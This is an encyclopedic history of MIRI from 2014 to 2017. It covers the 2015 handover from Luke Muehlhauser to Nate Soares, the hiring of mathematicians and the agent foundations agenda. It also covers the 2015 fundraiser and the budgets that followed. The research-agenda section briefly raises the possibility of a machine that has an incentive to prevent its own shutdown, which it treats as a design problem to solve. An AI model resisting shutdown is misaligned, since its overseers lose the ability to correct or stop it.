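# MIRI's 2015 change of leadership and the growth of its mathematical research staff, 2014–2017

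## MIRI's turn to mathematical research before 2015

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff work on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers intend, and have always focused mainly on systems more capable than people. For most of its first decade, MIRI ran conferences and published essays, and mathematics became its main work only in 2013. Between 2014 and 2017, it changed its executive director and hired a group of mathematicians, and part of that group later turned over.

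### The Singularity Institute, 2000–2012

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Until 2006, its stated purpose on tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later funded MIRI, describes a milder founding mission: to "help humanity prepare for the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence". Sometime between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality. "Friendly AI" became the institute's name for a machine that would keep humane values even while improving itself.

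Yudkowsky worked alone at the institute until 2004, doing early research. Tyler Emerson became executive director that March, and the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area a year later. Luke Muehlhauser, a later director, wrote in the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that most of the institute's effort was going into outreach by 2006 and continued to until early 2013. Its best-known outreach project was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that ran from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky also wrote the Sequences, a series of essays on how to reason well, and founded the discussion site LessWrong.

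In the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser explained why an AI organisation would produce essays on reasoning. He wrote that Yudkowsky's early, direct appeals about AI had attracted people who liked talking about future technology, and that their replies to his arguments read like free association. He thought writing about reasoning attracted a more useful audience. When he asked new donors and researchers how they had first found the institute, the most common answer in 2013 was Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which is also about reasoning, followed by the Sequences. He asked only people who had already become involved, so he did not hear from anyone the same writings had put off.

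### What Muehlhauser inherited and changed

Muehlhauser became executive director in 2011. That August the institute published its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) as part of an effort to be more open about its work. In the operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013), Muehlhauser describes how disorganized the institute was in mid-2012, some months after he took charge. To do one task, he would find that he first had to do two others, which required four documents nobody had written. Some forms required a figure that the payroll system would not load, or a project's cost, which nobody had been tracking. Because there was no central record of such information, he filled it in from memory or phoned around for it.

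The institute made routine administrative repairs. It changed its payroll provider, began recording staff hours by project, and linked a reliable database of donations to its list of contacts. It moved to a larger office two and a half blocks from the UC Berkeley campus. The board met less often and received a monthly summary instead. The institute also won an exemption from the annual cap on H-1B visas, the American work visas for skilled foreigners, which would matter for recruiting mathematicians from abroad.

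Muehlhauser acknowledged that for most of 2013 the improvements took up the time of MIRI's two executives, himself and his deputy Louie Helm. He thought he should have looked for technically able operations staff by mid-2012, and should have delegated the on-site logistics of some workshops instead of running them himself. He had also wanted numerical measures of progress and regular experiments on what worked, but made little headway on either. He was reviewing his own record as director, but the admissions run against his interest, and staff and donors could easily have contradicted his account of the practical changes.

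MIRI's fundraising improved less than its administration. MIRI's *2014 in Review* (2015) reports contributions of $1,237,557 for 2014, slightly below 2013, when a single gift of about $525,000 from a new donor, Jed McCaleb, had raised the total. Excluding McCaleb's gifts in both years, donations rose slightly. MIRI raised about 73 percent of the $1.7 million "stretch" goal in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014). Muehlhauser explained that soon after the goal was set he had decided to put recruiting ahead of fundraising, a choice he still thought correct.

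### A new name and a single activity

In mid-2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation, offered to buy the Singularity Summit from the Singularity Institute. The sale closed in December, and the two sides agreed that the institute would change its name to avoid confusion with the university. MIRI (2013) announced its new name in January 2013. The institute chose a bland name because researchers its staff consulted had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" one, and had warned that an organisation's work can drift away from a name that is too exact.

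Most of the proceeds from the sale were to go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), so the institute intended to hire researchers before it had planned what they would work on. It had meanwhile handed its courses in rational thinking to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and with the conference gone too, only research remained.

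Until early 2013, the staff had written explanations of existing arguments and strategic studies of how AI might develop and what could usefully be done about it, and had done some work on Friendly AI itself. After dozens of hours of planning between January and March 2013, with advice from more than twenty outsiders, they chose to focus on the mathematical part of Friendly AI. The reasons MIRI (2013) gave in its strategy post that April were largely practical. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had taken up public outreach, and MIRI could not match their prestige. Good strategic research was hard to buy because few people knew enough to do it and newcomers had little clear writing to learn from. A mathematician, however, could work on a precisely stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's beliefs about AI. The staff pointed out that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented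 on a draft of one of their results within hours of its appearing online.

One speaker in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), held that October, gave somewhat different reasons from Yudkowsky's. The speaker thought that nobody else was going to start on the technical work, and that some insights about strategy would come only to people doing it.

A comment from Gowers is weak evidence that many academics would take up the problems. By the end of the year, Muehlhauser himself was less optimistic about this. He wrote that the workshops had introduced the problems to many new researchers, but that less independent work had followed than he had hoped.

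### Workshops as a way of finding people

Those workshops were modeled on a small experiment. From 11 to 18 November 2012, according to MIRI (2013), Yudkowsky worked with Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They developed a new kind of probabilistic logic. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The four found a partial way around this theorem by using probabilities instead of truth and falsity.

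MIRI held five more workshops in 2013, most of which it expected to cost only about $5,000 each. The low cost was much of their appeal. The staff did not yet know which problems were tractable or who would be good at them, and a week with a dozen people was a cheaper way to find out than paying a researcher's salary.

| Workshop | Participants | Length | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 4 | 1 week | Logic, probability and self-reference | The probabilistic logic described above |
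| April 2013 | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | 3 weeks | As many open problems as possible | Clear progress on three of them |
| July 2013 | 8 | 1 week | Reasoning with limited powers of deduction; agents that reason about themselves | Less progress per day than in April |
| September 2013 | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory | New test problems and some progress on formal definitions |
| November 2013, Oxford | 11 | 1 week | Same as July | Partial results that fed into December |
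| December 2013 | 13 | 1 week | Same as July | Seven technical reports |

One of the three April successes, for example, concerned the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire and his collaborators studied computer programs that play the game once, after reading each other's source code. Each program decides what to do by searching for a proof about how its opponent will behave. Some of these programs cooperate with one another, and no opponent can exploit them. The problem is only loosely related to AI, and anyone interested in logic can work on it.

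The workshops worked well for screening researchers. Between June and December 2013, MIRI received 227 serious applications to attend. By the end of the year, the staff had assessed 180 of them and thought a third were promising, and 23 of the promising applicants attended a workshop that year. About half of those 23 had little or no previous contact with MIRI. In all, 35 researchers took part in 2013.

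The workshops were less effective as a way of building a field. Almost all the participants were under thirty and had published little, and only three held faculty posts at assistant professor level or above. Established researchers told Muehlhauser that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that it took more effort to follow than they cared to spend. By mid-2014 the staff had also concluded that newcomers could seldom contribute at a workshop without better tutorials and more time with the problems beforehand. MIRI held only one research workshop in 2014, in May, and invited only people who had been to one before. For everyone else it published a study guide and launched MIRIx, a programme that paid for local groups to meet and work through the research. There were fourteen MIRIx groups by early 2015.

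Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in its whole previous history. The earlier publications consisted of only a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three somewhat technical papers. He added that Yudkowsky's unpublished work from those earlier years far outweighed all of the 2013 research, but outsiders could not check this.

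### The hires of March 2014

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Muehlhauser defended this ratio by arguing that able administrators were easier to find than able researchers, so MIRI should employ enough administrators that researchers didn't have to do grant applications, event planning and bibliographies.

Benya Fallenstein (spelled Benja in many documents of the time) and Nate Soares both came to MIRI through the workshops. Fallenstein had attended four of them and contributed several new results, including an approach to how a program could trust a modified version of itself. Soares took a quicker route. MIRI had put a list of recommended courses on its website in March 2013, and he studied enough of the textbooks on it to earn a place at the December workshop. MIRI wrote in its hiring announcement that he had shown an ability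 there to contribute "in a variety of ways, including writing". Muehlhauser thought Soares could not have attended without that studying.

Muehlhauser (2014) announced the hires at a party in Berkeley on 13 March 2014, telling MIRI's longtime followers there that they could mark the date: "March 2014, MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team." Fallenstein was in Britain and Soares in Seattle, so neither attended. They started in April and, with Yudkowsky, made up a research staff of three.

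Growth then stalled for the rest of the year. Muehlhauser wrote in early 2015 that the research programme had expanded less than he had planned, mostly because he lacked the staff to start new recruiting efforts. The next full-time researcher, LaVictoire, arrived only in March 2015, a few months before Muehlhauser left. Even so, the institute counted fourteen technical papers and reports for 2014, up from ten for 2013, and seven of those ten had been unusually short.

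### The agent foundations agenda

The most important of the 2014 papers described what the team thought it was working on. AI researchers had begun to ask what they and their students could do about the risks, and MIRI had no single document to give them. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced such an overview on 23 December 2014, with six supporting papers. The overview was first called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI retitled it in 2016 to distinguish it from a second research programme, and it has since been known as the agent foundations agenda. An "agent" here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals.

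In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) chose problems that they thought people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that nobody could safely leave for a future AI to solve. They grouped these problems under six topics, four of which concern how to build an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all.

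Naturalized induction, which MIRI placed under the heading of realistic world-models, is the problem of how a program should learn about a world that contains the program itself. The standard mathematical theory of learning treats the learner as separate from the world it observes. Logical uncertainty is the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not yet been able to prove or refute. Decision theory has to explain what would happen if a program took some action other than the one its code makes inevitable. For example, when a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the usual cause-and-effect reasoning recommends betrayal, although the copy will do the same and both will be worse off than if they had cooperated. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about a successor more intelligent than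 oneself, whose actions one cannot fully predict. The natural approach of trusting a successor that reasons as one does conflicts with theorems by Kurt Gödel and others, which show that a formal system that proves its own soundness in this way is inconsistent.

The remaining topics deal with human mistakes. Error tolerance means designing a system that lets its makers correct it. The test case is a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Value specification is the problem of getting a machine to learn what people want when nobody can write it down exactly.

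### An example from the digits of pi

Logical uncertainty became the most productive of these topics for MIRI. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of the statement "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7". No computer can calculate pi that far, but each of the ten numerals makes up about a tenth of the digits computed so far, and someone who knows this would put the chance that the statement is true at about 10 percent.

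Ordinary probability theory is incompatible with that answer. Under its rules, anything that follows logically from what one already accepts has probability 1, and anything that contradicts it has probability 0. The definition of pi settles every one of its digits, so the statement about the 7 must have probability exactly 1 or exactly 0, and a reasoner that cannot finish the calculation does not know which. The theory can represent ignorance about the world, such as what lies behind a door, but not ignorance about the consequences of what one already knows.

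The reasoner also can't rely on a theorem that the digits are evenly spread. Billions of computed digits look even, but Google DeepMind's *Normality of mathematical constants* lists as an open problem whether pi is "normal", meaning roughly that all strings of digits of the same length occur equally often in the long run. The 10 percent therefore comes from an observed but unproven pattern. Mathematicians make such guesses all the time. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), a post on a mathematics blog, mentions rules of thumb that number theorists use to put probabilities on statements too complicated to check. But mathematicians lacked a general account of when such a guess is reasonable.

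The MIRI post gives two requirements for such an account. A good reasoner should pick up frequencies, as with the 7, and it should respect logical relations between statements before it can prove any of them. For instance, the far-off digit must be exactly one of ten numerals, so the ten probabilities should add up to 1. Both requirements are easy to meet with pi, since ten times a tenth is 1. It is harder to find a single procedure that meets them for every statement in the language of arithmetic.

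Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, so the reasoner has to spread its belief over all the consistent ways of settling them. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive way to do this, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no program can even approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that it was not yet clear which properties such a scheme should have, or which were possible together. MIRI's researchers met the two demands separately by the spring of 2016, and both at once later that year with a method called logical induction.

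Mathematical logicians study what formal systems can prove and what programs can compute, and few programmers or machine-learning researchers are trained to do this. The workshops had already been attracting people with roughly the right background. Of the 35 researchers who came in 2013, fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics.

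## The 2015 handover from Luke Muehlhauser to Nate Soares

On 6 May 2015 Muehlhauser told supporters that he was leaving MIRI for a research job at GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for charities whose work is well supported by evidence, and that Soares would succeed him. Soares had co-written MIRI's published research agenda and would now give up most of his work on it. He took over on 1 June, the day Muehlhauser was due to start at GiveWell.

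### A unanimous choice

In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser gave his "passion for doing research" as his reason for leaving. He wrote that he had been reluctant to give up his research position when the board asked him to become director in 2011. He mentioned no disagreement with MIRI and promised to keep supporting it as a donor and close adviser. A farewell letter to donors would be unlikely to mention grievances, but the jobs he took next fit the reason he gave.

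The board backed Soares unanimously, as Muehlhauser (2015) repeated in the *June 2015 Newsletter*. Muehlhauser was a board member, so he had a say in choosing his successor. He called Soares the board's "top choice", which suggests it considered other people, though he didn't name any. His reasons were Soares's commitment to the mission, technical ability, hard work and speed in learning new skills. He also thought Soares worked well with others, communicated clearly and could think through large strategic questions.

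Management experience was not among the reasons. In the same letter, Muehlhauser invited people with "significant executive experience" to apply to MIRI and warned that it would need more executives and researchers after he left and Soares moved out of research.

### Muehlhauser at Open Philanthropy

Muehlhauser's post at GiveWell led to a career at Open Philanthropy because the two organisations still shared a staff. When GiveWell (2015) set out its plans for that year, five of its 18 full-time employees worked mainly on what was then called the Open Philanthropy Project, which it ran with the foundation Good Ventures. Karnofsky (2016), in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, wrote that the project's goals for 2015 had mostly concerned hiring, and that its team had roughly doubled in a year. The project later became a separate grantmaker, and Open Philanthropy gives 2015 as the year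 Muehlhauser joined it.

He worked there first as a research analyst, then as a senior research analyst. His subjects included the social sciences, global catastrophic risks, forecasting and the question of which animals are conscious. By 2021, when he published *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he was leading the organisation's work on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop AI.

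Open Philanthropy also became one of MIRI's main funders, and the published accounts do not establish whether Muehlhauser had any part in its grants to his old employer. In explaining its 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy attributed the judgments to Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky, and did not mention Muehlhauser. It said it had preferred newer papers for review partly because Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have collaborated on older ones. Since it took that care over Christiano, it would probably have disclosed a former MIRI director's role in the decision. Open Philanthropy (2017) also did not name him when it gave its reasons for renewing the grant, and a committee investigated the next one, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). He may still have given colleagues informal advice, or he may have formally stood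 aside.

### The new director

Soares had been a software engineer at Google before MIRI hired him in the spring of 2014. In the post introducing himself as director, he counted a dozen papers written in a little over a year, half of them with him as primary author. Six of the dozen belonged to the technical agenda, which the team had compiled in time for a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, organised the conference, which produced an open letter along with a list of research priorities that cited MIRI's agenda extensively. Soares had also spoken at three other conferences and put together a study guide for students who wanted to enter the field.

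Soares had led a student robotics team, managed two volunteer theatres, presided over an entrepreneurs' club and co-founded "a startup or two", but he wrote that this was his first professional leadership role. He said he would rely on the board, MIRI's advisers and Muehlhauser, with whom he had spent much of the previous few weeks talking.

### What Soares meant to do

On 11 June, in his second week, Soares spent three hours answering more than thirty questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He repeated that his first priority was to expand the research team. Jessica Taylor had already agreed to start in August, and he hoped to hire a few more people by the end of the year.

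When someone asked what he would do differently, Soares said he thought the biggest shift would be towards "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He added that Muehlhauser would probably have done the same after enlarging the team, and that he himself simply had opportunities that had not existed a year earlier. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, and the Puerto Rico conference had made the risks of advanced AI a respectable subject. Journals had rejected several of MIRI's papers because of their "weird AI motivation", and Soares expected that to happen less often.

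Soares said that once the first team was growing steadily, MIRI might expand it faster or start a second team with a different approach to alignment. He left that decision for later. MIRI announced a second research programme, based on machine learning, in May 2016.

Asked to name MIRI's biggest mistake, Soares instead said that the old Singularity Institute had made "some obvious mistakes" and pointed to a critique that Karnofsky had published in 2012. Muehlhauser had tried to teach him three lessons about being a director: to systematise, automate or outsource routine work; to focus on the biggest constraint instead of trying to do everything that seems important enough; and to rely less on his own theories and more on advice from people who have succeeded at something similar. Soares said it remained to be seen whether he had learned any of them.

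He said the biggest success was MIRI's part in bringing long-term AI alignment to the world's attention. That success came mostly from the years of writing and persuasion before MIRI turned to mathematics. His lesson was not to disregard intellectual capital.

He also listed the measures by which he would judge the institute. Most counted activity: forum posts, papers, conferences attended, research associates, people who had been to a workshop, and the size of the research team. The number of people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result was a better test. He called the researchers' progress on the core problems "a very fuzzy metric" and gave that as his reason for tracking the other measures.

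### His defence of the research he inherited

Soares did not propose to change what the researchers worked on. He hoped that within five years they would have what he called "fully naturalized AIXI". AIXI, Marcus Hutter's equation for an ideally intelligent agent, assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it acts on. Soares wanted a theory that kept the unlimited computing power but put the agent inside the world and gave it a goal there. He admitted that nobody knew how to write a program that would reliably fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, even on an infinitely fast computer. He called the five-year timeline "wildly optimistic" and said he would be pleased with concrete progress on any one topic in the agenda.

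Several questioners doubted the whole approach. One asked how mathematicians with no advanced AI to experiment on could tell whether their work would ever matter. Soares answered that mathematics also gives sharp feedback. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, had proposed a formal definition of an agent that would be indifferent to certain changes in its goals, and Fallenstein had then found a way to blackmail that agent. Soares compared the work to Andrei Kolmogorov's in the 1930s, which gave probability theory its axioms before anyone could test how useful they would be.

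A proof of this kind can show that a proposal fails at its own task, but it cannot settle the questioner's real worry, which was whether engineers will ever build anything resembling the agents in the proposal. A reader named John Maxwell drew a useful distinction in a reply, writing that MIRI's work might have tight feedback without being experimental. Soares named ways the research could turn out to be irrelevant, such as the theory coming too late or people being able to build safe AI without understanding why it worked. He thought the second unlikely enough that he would not "bet the universe on it".

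Another questioner worried that the research might do harm by helping careless developers. Soares conceded that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring advanced AI closer. He said he would accept this because he preferred ten years spent building on solid foundations to twenty years that ended in a hurried patch. His argument depends on his belief that AI would go badly by default, so that speeding it up would mostly bring forward a disaster that was coming anyway. Someone who thinks the default outcome is fairly good has much more to lose by speeding up AI in exchange for better foundations.

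### What the appointment cost

MIRI began 2015 with three full-time researchers: Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. LaVictoire became the fourth in March, but the number fell back to three when Soares moved into management. In June, Soares said these three had to run workshops, assess possible recruits, go to conferences, do the research, write it up and try to get it published.

Hiring more researchers was the first priority, he said, but writing was also "a huge bottleneck", and Soares had been one of the team's most productive writers. Soares expected to think "lots less about specific math problems" and to spend the time engaging with academics and working on global coordination, the effort to keep countries and companies from racing each other to build AI.

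In MIRI's review of 2015, Malo Bourgon (2016) put the research staff at six by the end of the year. Four people had joined, and Soares had moved to what Bourgon called "a non-research role". Soares lost much of his research time but still did some research. Bourgon credited him, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with improving MIRI's preferred theory of rational choice during the year, and Soares also co-authored the 2016 paper on logical induction.

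### Bourgon and the return to research

Soares got the time back by delegating his administrative work, some of it immediately. Muehlhauser had signed the June newsletter, but in *July 2015 Newsletter*, Bensinger (2015) introduced himself as the outreach coordinator who would keep readers informed. MIRI was also advertising for an office manager.

On 30 March 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that Malo Bourgon would be its chief operating officer and second-in-command. Bourgon had studied engineering at the University of Guelph, where he worked on a way to detect inefficient electric motors while they were running. He joined the institute in early 2012, soon after finishing his master's degree, and by 2016 only Yudkowsky had been there longer.

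In the announcement, Soares wrote that Muehlhauser had supplied the vision and planning for the institute's earlier reforms and that Bourgon had done most of the implementation. Bourgon, alone or with his university friend Alex Vermeer, had set up nearly every system and piece of software in the office. He had coordinated the first research workshops and worked out the immigration procedure that let MIRI hire Fallenstein from abroad. He had also planned MIRI's campaign for a one-day charity drive in 2014, which brought in $171,575 in donations and prizes. At least $61,330 of that came from outside the usual donors.

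As chief operating officer he took over the finances, events, internal systems and supervision of the operations staff. He also helped with strategy and had begun to represent MIRI in meetings with foundations, government agencies and AI companies. Soares expected the new arrangement to give him more time for "strategy, recruiting, fundraising, and research".

The change meant that some work now waited on Bourgon instead. In October 2016, MIRI held another question session on the Effective Altruism Forum (MIRI 2016), and someone asked about the past year's biggest mistake. Bourgon said he had delegated too little in his new job. Several projects had waited on him unnecessarily and slipped by a few months, and he had finished the review of 2015 much later than he wanted.

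Soares answered that the team had probably spent too much time writing up results and research proposals, although in June 2015 he had put writing and publishing more "very high" on his list of priorities. He said it had been important to get the papers on logical induction and the machine-learning agenda right, but the team could have written less, and faster. He also regretted how he had explained MIRI's reasoning to Open Philanthropy. He had wasted a good deal of time by assuming that the two sides shared more concepts than they did.

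By April 2017, nearly two years after becoming director, Soares had moved further back towards research. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), he had handed staff management and other administration to Bourgon and much of the general communications work to Bensinger. He still set the institute's strategy, but he spent more time working on technical problems and deciding which ones the team should work on. Senior staff had become keener to make this change because they had come to think that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever a person can, might arrive sooner than they had expected.

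### Research and outreach

The 2013 decision to concentrate on research had left open how much outreach MIRI should still do. In the October 2016 session, Bensinger estimated that the staff spent about six hours on research for every hour on outreach. He was "eyeballing it", though employees kept rough records of their hours. Bourgon put little weight on those records, especially for researchers. For example, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician hired in 2015, had come up with logical induction on his walk to work.

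Despite the six-to-one ratio, Bensinger thought the hours spent on outreach were probably rising. Its share was falling because the research team was growing faster. The staff now talked mostly to AI research groups, hoping to work with them, and did less to spread their ideas among intellectuals and futurists in general. Bensinger said that in 2014 and 2015 they had been unsure whether anyone else would meet the new demand for information about AI risk. By late 2016 researchers at OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford were doing so, and he thought they were better placed than MIRI to persuade sceptics.

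In 2016, researchers at several leading institutions published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presented safety as a set of ordinary machine-learning problems. In response, MIRI cut back its outreach to the AI community at large and spent the time working more closely with people its staff already knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. This was narrower than the engagement with the academic mainstream that Soares had described in his second week.

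### Whether the transition "went smoothly"

In his review of 2015, Bourgon wrote that the transition "went smoothly, attesting to our organizational robustness". Soares had promoted him a few months earlier, so he was not a neutral judge, but some of what he reported is easy to check. In the seven months after the change, MIRI hired three full-time researchers, moved to larger offices and ran its most successful fundraiser to date. Soares dropped Muehlhauser's practice of writing a mid-year strategic plan and made the plans for 2015 depend on how much the fundraiser raised.

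Bourgon's history helps to explain why the handover caused so little disruption. He had built most of the office's systems, and both he and Vermeer stayed. Muehlhauser also remained available for advice.

Outside comment at the time was warm but not very informative. Three weeks before Soares started, Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, congratulated both men on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and praised Muehlhauser's "awesome job". A LessWrong reader wrote that Muehlhauser had always sounded hard to replace, but that this worry mysteriously vanished when they saw he was handing over to Soares.

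When Open Philanthropy investigated MIRI as a potential funder in 2016, Beckstead asked MIRI's staff about their management practices as well as their budget. The published account contains no complaint about the handover or Soares's management. Open Philanthropy did object that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways" and that some of its staff had behaved unprofessionally, which risked putting mainstream researchers off the subject. It gave no dates, so some or all of this may have happened before Soares took charge. But it also found that MIRI still had only limited engagement with mainstream academia. Soares had wanted to change this more than anything else, but after a year he had not changed it enough to satisfy Open Philanthropy.

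Bourgon's verdict is therefore right in the limited sense that MIRI kept working and growing through the change. Nobody outside MIRI seems to have examined whether a more experienced manager would have done better, or what the team would have produced if Soares had stayed a researcher.

### The 2023 succession

Soares remained executive director for eight years. Malo Bourgon took over the senior position on a trial basis in February 2023 and officially in June, and Soares became president. MIRI did not announce the change publicly until that October, as Bourgon (2024) recalled in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Bourgon's title was chief executive officer because MIRI reserves the word "director" for members of its board, and he, unlike Soares, was not on it.

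Soares described the change as largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", since Bourgon had run the institute day to day for many years. He also wrote that morale had been low "in recent years" and that he had seen few hopeful paths ahead. These remarks concern the end of his tenure and are not evidence about 2015. Public alarm about AI had since opened new political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

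MIRI (2023) announced that its top priority had shifted from technical research to broad public communication. Muehlhauser, by contrast, argued in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks comes from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, not from "splashy public communications".

Yudkowsky became chair of the board in the same reorganisation. MIRI said the appointment reflected how much his views already influenced its strategy. Vermeer succeeded Bourgon as chief operating officer. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each a separate budget to fund the work he preferred.

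## The 2015 fundraiser and the budgets that followed

In July 2015, less than two months after Soares became director, MIRI asked its donors to decide how fast it should grow and published plans for what it would do with anything up to $6 million. In earlier years it had usually raised and spent about $1 million a year. Its summer fundraisers had brought in an average of $340,000 over the previous five years, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016).

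### Five targets

Charities often run matching drives, in which a large donor promises to add a dollar for every dollar other people give, but MIRI did not run one that summer. Soares (2015) explained that the large donors who would normally have matched donations were giving to the drive directly. A match adds to a charity's income only if the large donor would otherwise have kept the money, and these donors evidently would not have. In place of a match, MIRI described what it would do at each of five funding levels. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum liked this because it made the effect of a possible donation clearer.

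If it raised $250,000, MIRI planned for "continued growth" (MIRI 2015). It could continue all its current work and hire one to three researchers, in addition to the three it had and the two about to start, while keeping enough in reserve to cover twelve months of planned spending. At $500,000, it would expand to about ten core researchers and take on some side projects, such as hiring one or two type theory specialists.

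Reaching the $1.5 million target would have changed how MIRI recruited. Until then it had chosen from mathematicians and computer scientists who had contacted it on their own initiative. Halfway through the drive, MIRI proposed to hire a "research steward", someone with enough technical ability to interest rising mathematicians in its problems, and to send staff to speak to graduating classes at universities such as MIT and Stanford. It also wanted to pay more, because it had lost potential researchers who needed to support a family on one income or felt pressure to earn as much as their peers.

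With $3 million, MIRI would improve its equipment, hold specialised conferences and programming tournaments, and begin to extend the time it could operate on its reserves. With $6 million, it would start a second research team to work on alignment from a different angle alongside the first.

The drive passed $400,000 on 7 August, a week after reaching the first target. It closed at the end of the month with $631,957 from 263 donors, beating MIRI's previous record by more than $200,000. In December, MIRI (2015) gave much of the credit to donors of between $5,000 and $50,000, who were far more numerous than in earlier drives. The total was above the second target of $500,000 but less than half of the third, so donors could fairly hold MIRI to what it had promised for the second.

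### What became of the promises

Soares had written that at this level the team would grow to ten core researchers "over the course of the year". The team had six at the end of 2015. MIRI deliberately slowed its hiring in the first half of 2016 so that the new people could settle in. When the next fundraiser opened in September 2016, the team had seven researchers, one of them in a fixed-term junior post. In March 2017, a year and a half after the summer drive closed, MIRI (2017) reported that it still had seven and expected to reach ten within three or four months. It hired two more soon after, but others left during the year.

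The summer's money also paid for work by people not counted as core researchers. Before 2015, MIRI's research associates, who worked from other institutions, were mostly unpaid. MIRI began paying them after the fundraiser, and by September 2016 it had five associates and two interns on contract.

The plan to hire type theorists achieved less. Type theory sorts the expressions of a formal language into types, so that a computer can reject any that do not fit together. It underlies several of the languages in which people write programs along with machine-checked proofs about them. MIRI explained in *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) that it wanted to study programs that reason about very similar programs. Doing this in such a language requires a program that can manipulate another program in the same language and check its types. As far as MIRI knew, nobody had yet managed this, though there had been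 promising first steps.

With the right tools, MIRI's researchers could have tested their ideas about self-reference in running code instead of on whiteboards. MIRI also expected the tools to have everyday uses. For example, an operating system might contain a component that verifies the other parts, and that component would need to check that replacing itself with a more powerful verifier was safe.

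MIRI advertised the post and held a workshop on type theory in April 2016, and an intern named Jack Gallagher started work on the project. By March 2017 MIRI had still not hired a specialist, and it decided to leave the post unfilled for at least another six months while it brought in more core researchers.

The third promise was a programme for visiting scholars. MIRI had planned to pay professors' salaries for a summer while they worked in Berkeley on problems of common interest, perhaps along with a few graduate students. On the advice of its research advisers, it instead ran a colloquium series in 2016 with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Bourgon, more than fifty researchers came for short stays over about three weeks. The series included eighteen talks and three weekend workshops. Among the speakers were Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, and Tom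 Dietterich, president of the field's main American association.

Holding a colloquium instead of hosting a few summer visitors probably made the programme better as outreach but worse as a source of research. The colloquium reached far more people. But a professor who spends a whole summer on a problem may well write a paper about it, while someone who comes for a few days is more likely to learn more about what MIRI does.

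MIRI also partly carried out its plan for the top fundraising target of $6 million, which was for a second team to pursue a second approach to alignment. In the summer of 2016, MIRI (2016) said that its new machine-learning agenda would take up about half of its research effort from then on. Instead of forming a second team, the existing researchers divided themselves between the two agendas, so the original one had fewer people working on it than the team's total of seven.

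### The budget for 2016

In December 2015, Soares drew up a budget of $1,825,000 for the coming year, based on the result of the summer fundraiser. The largest part, $700,000, was for the pay and benefits of existing researchers, including those on contract. Administrative staff would cost $475,000. Workshops, retreats and other research events would cost $250,000, and general running costs would be another $250,000, including a little over $100,000 for office rent.

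That left $150,000 for new research staff, about 8 percent of the total. Soares warned that this amount could change a lot depending on when new people started. He expected administration and running costs to stay fairly steady as the team grew, so that most of the money from later fundraisers could go to researchers.

MIRI again set several targets for the winter drive that accompanied this budget. It needed $150,000 to keep its runway steady in early 2016 and $450,000 to be much more confident that it could sustain its growth. It raised $351,298 from 175 donors. The drive had no official match, but a poker player known as Ferruell offered to match up to $50,000 in donations made through Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group with close ties to the poker world.

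### Income and spending, 2014–2017

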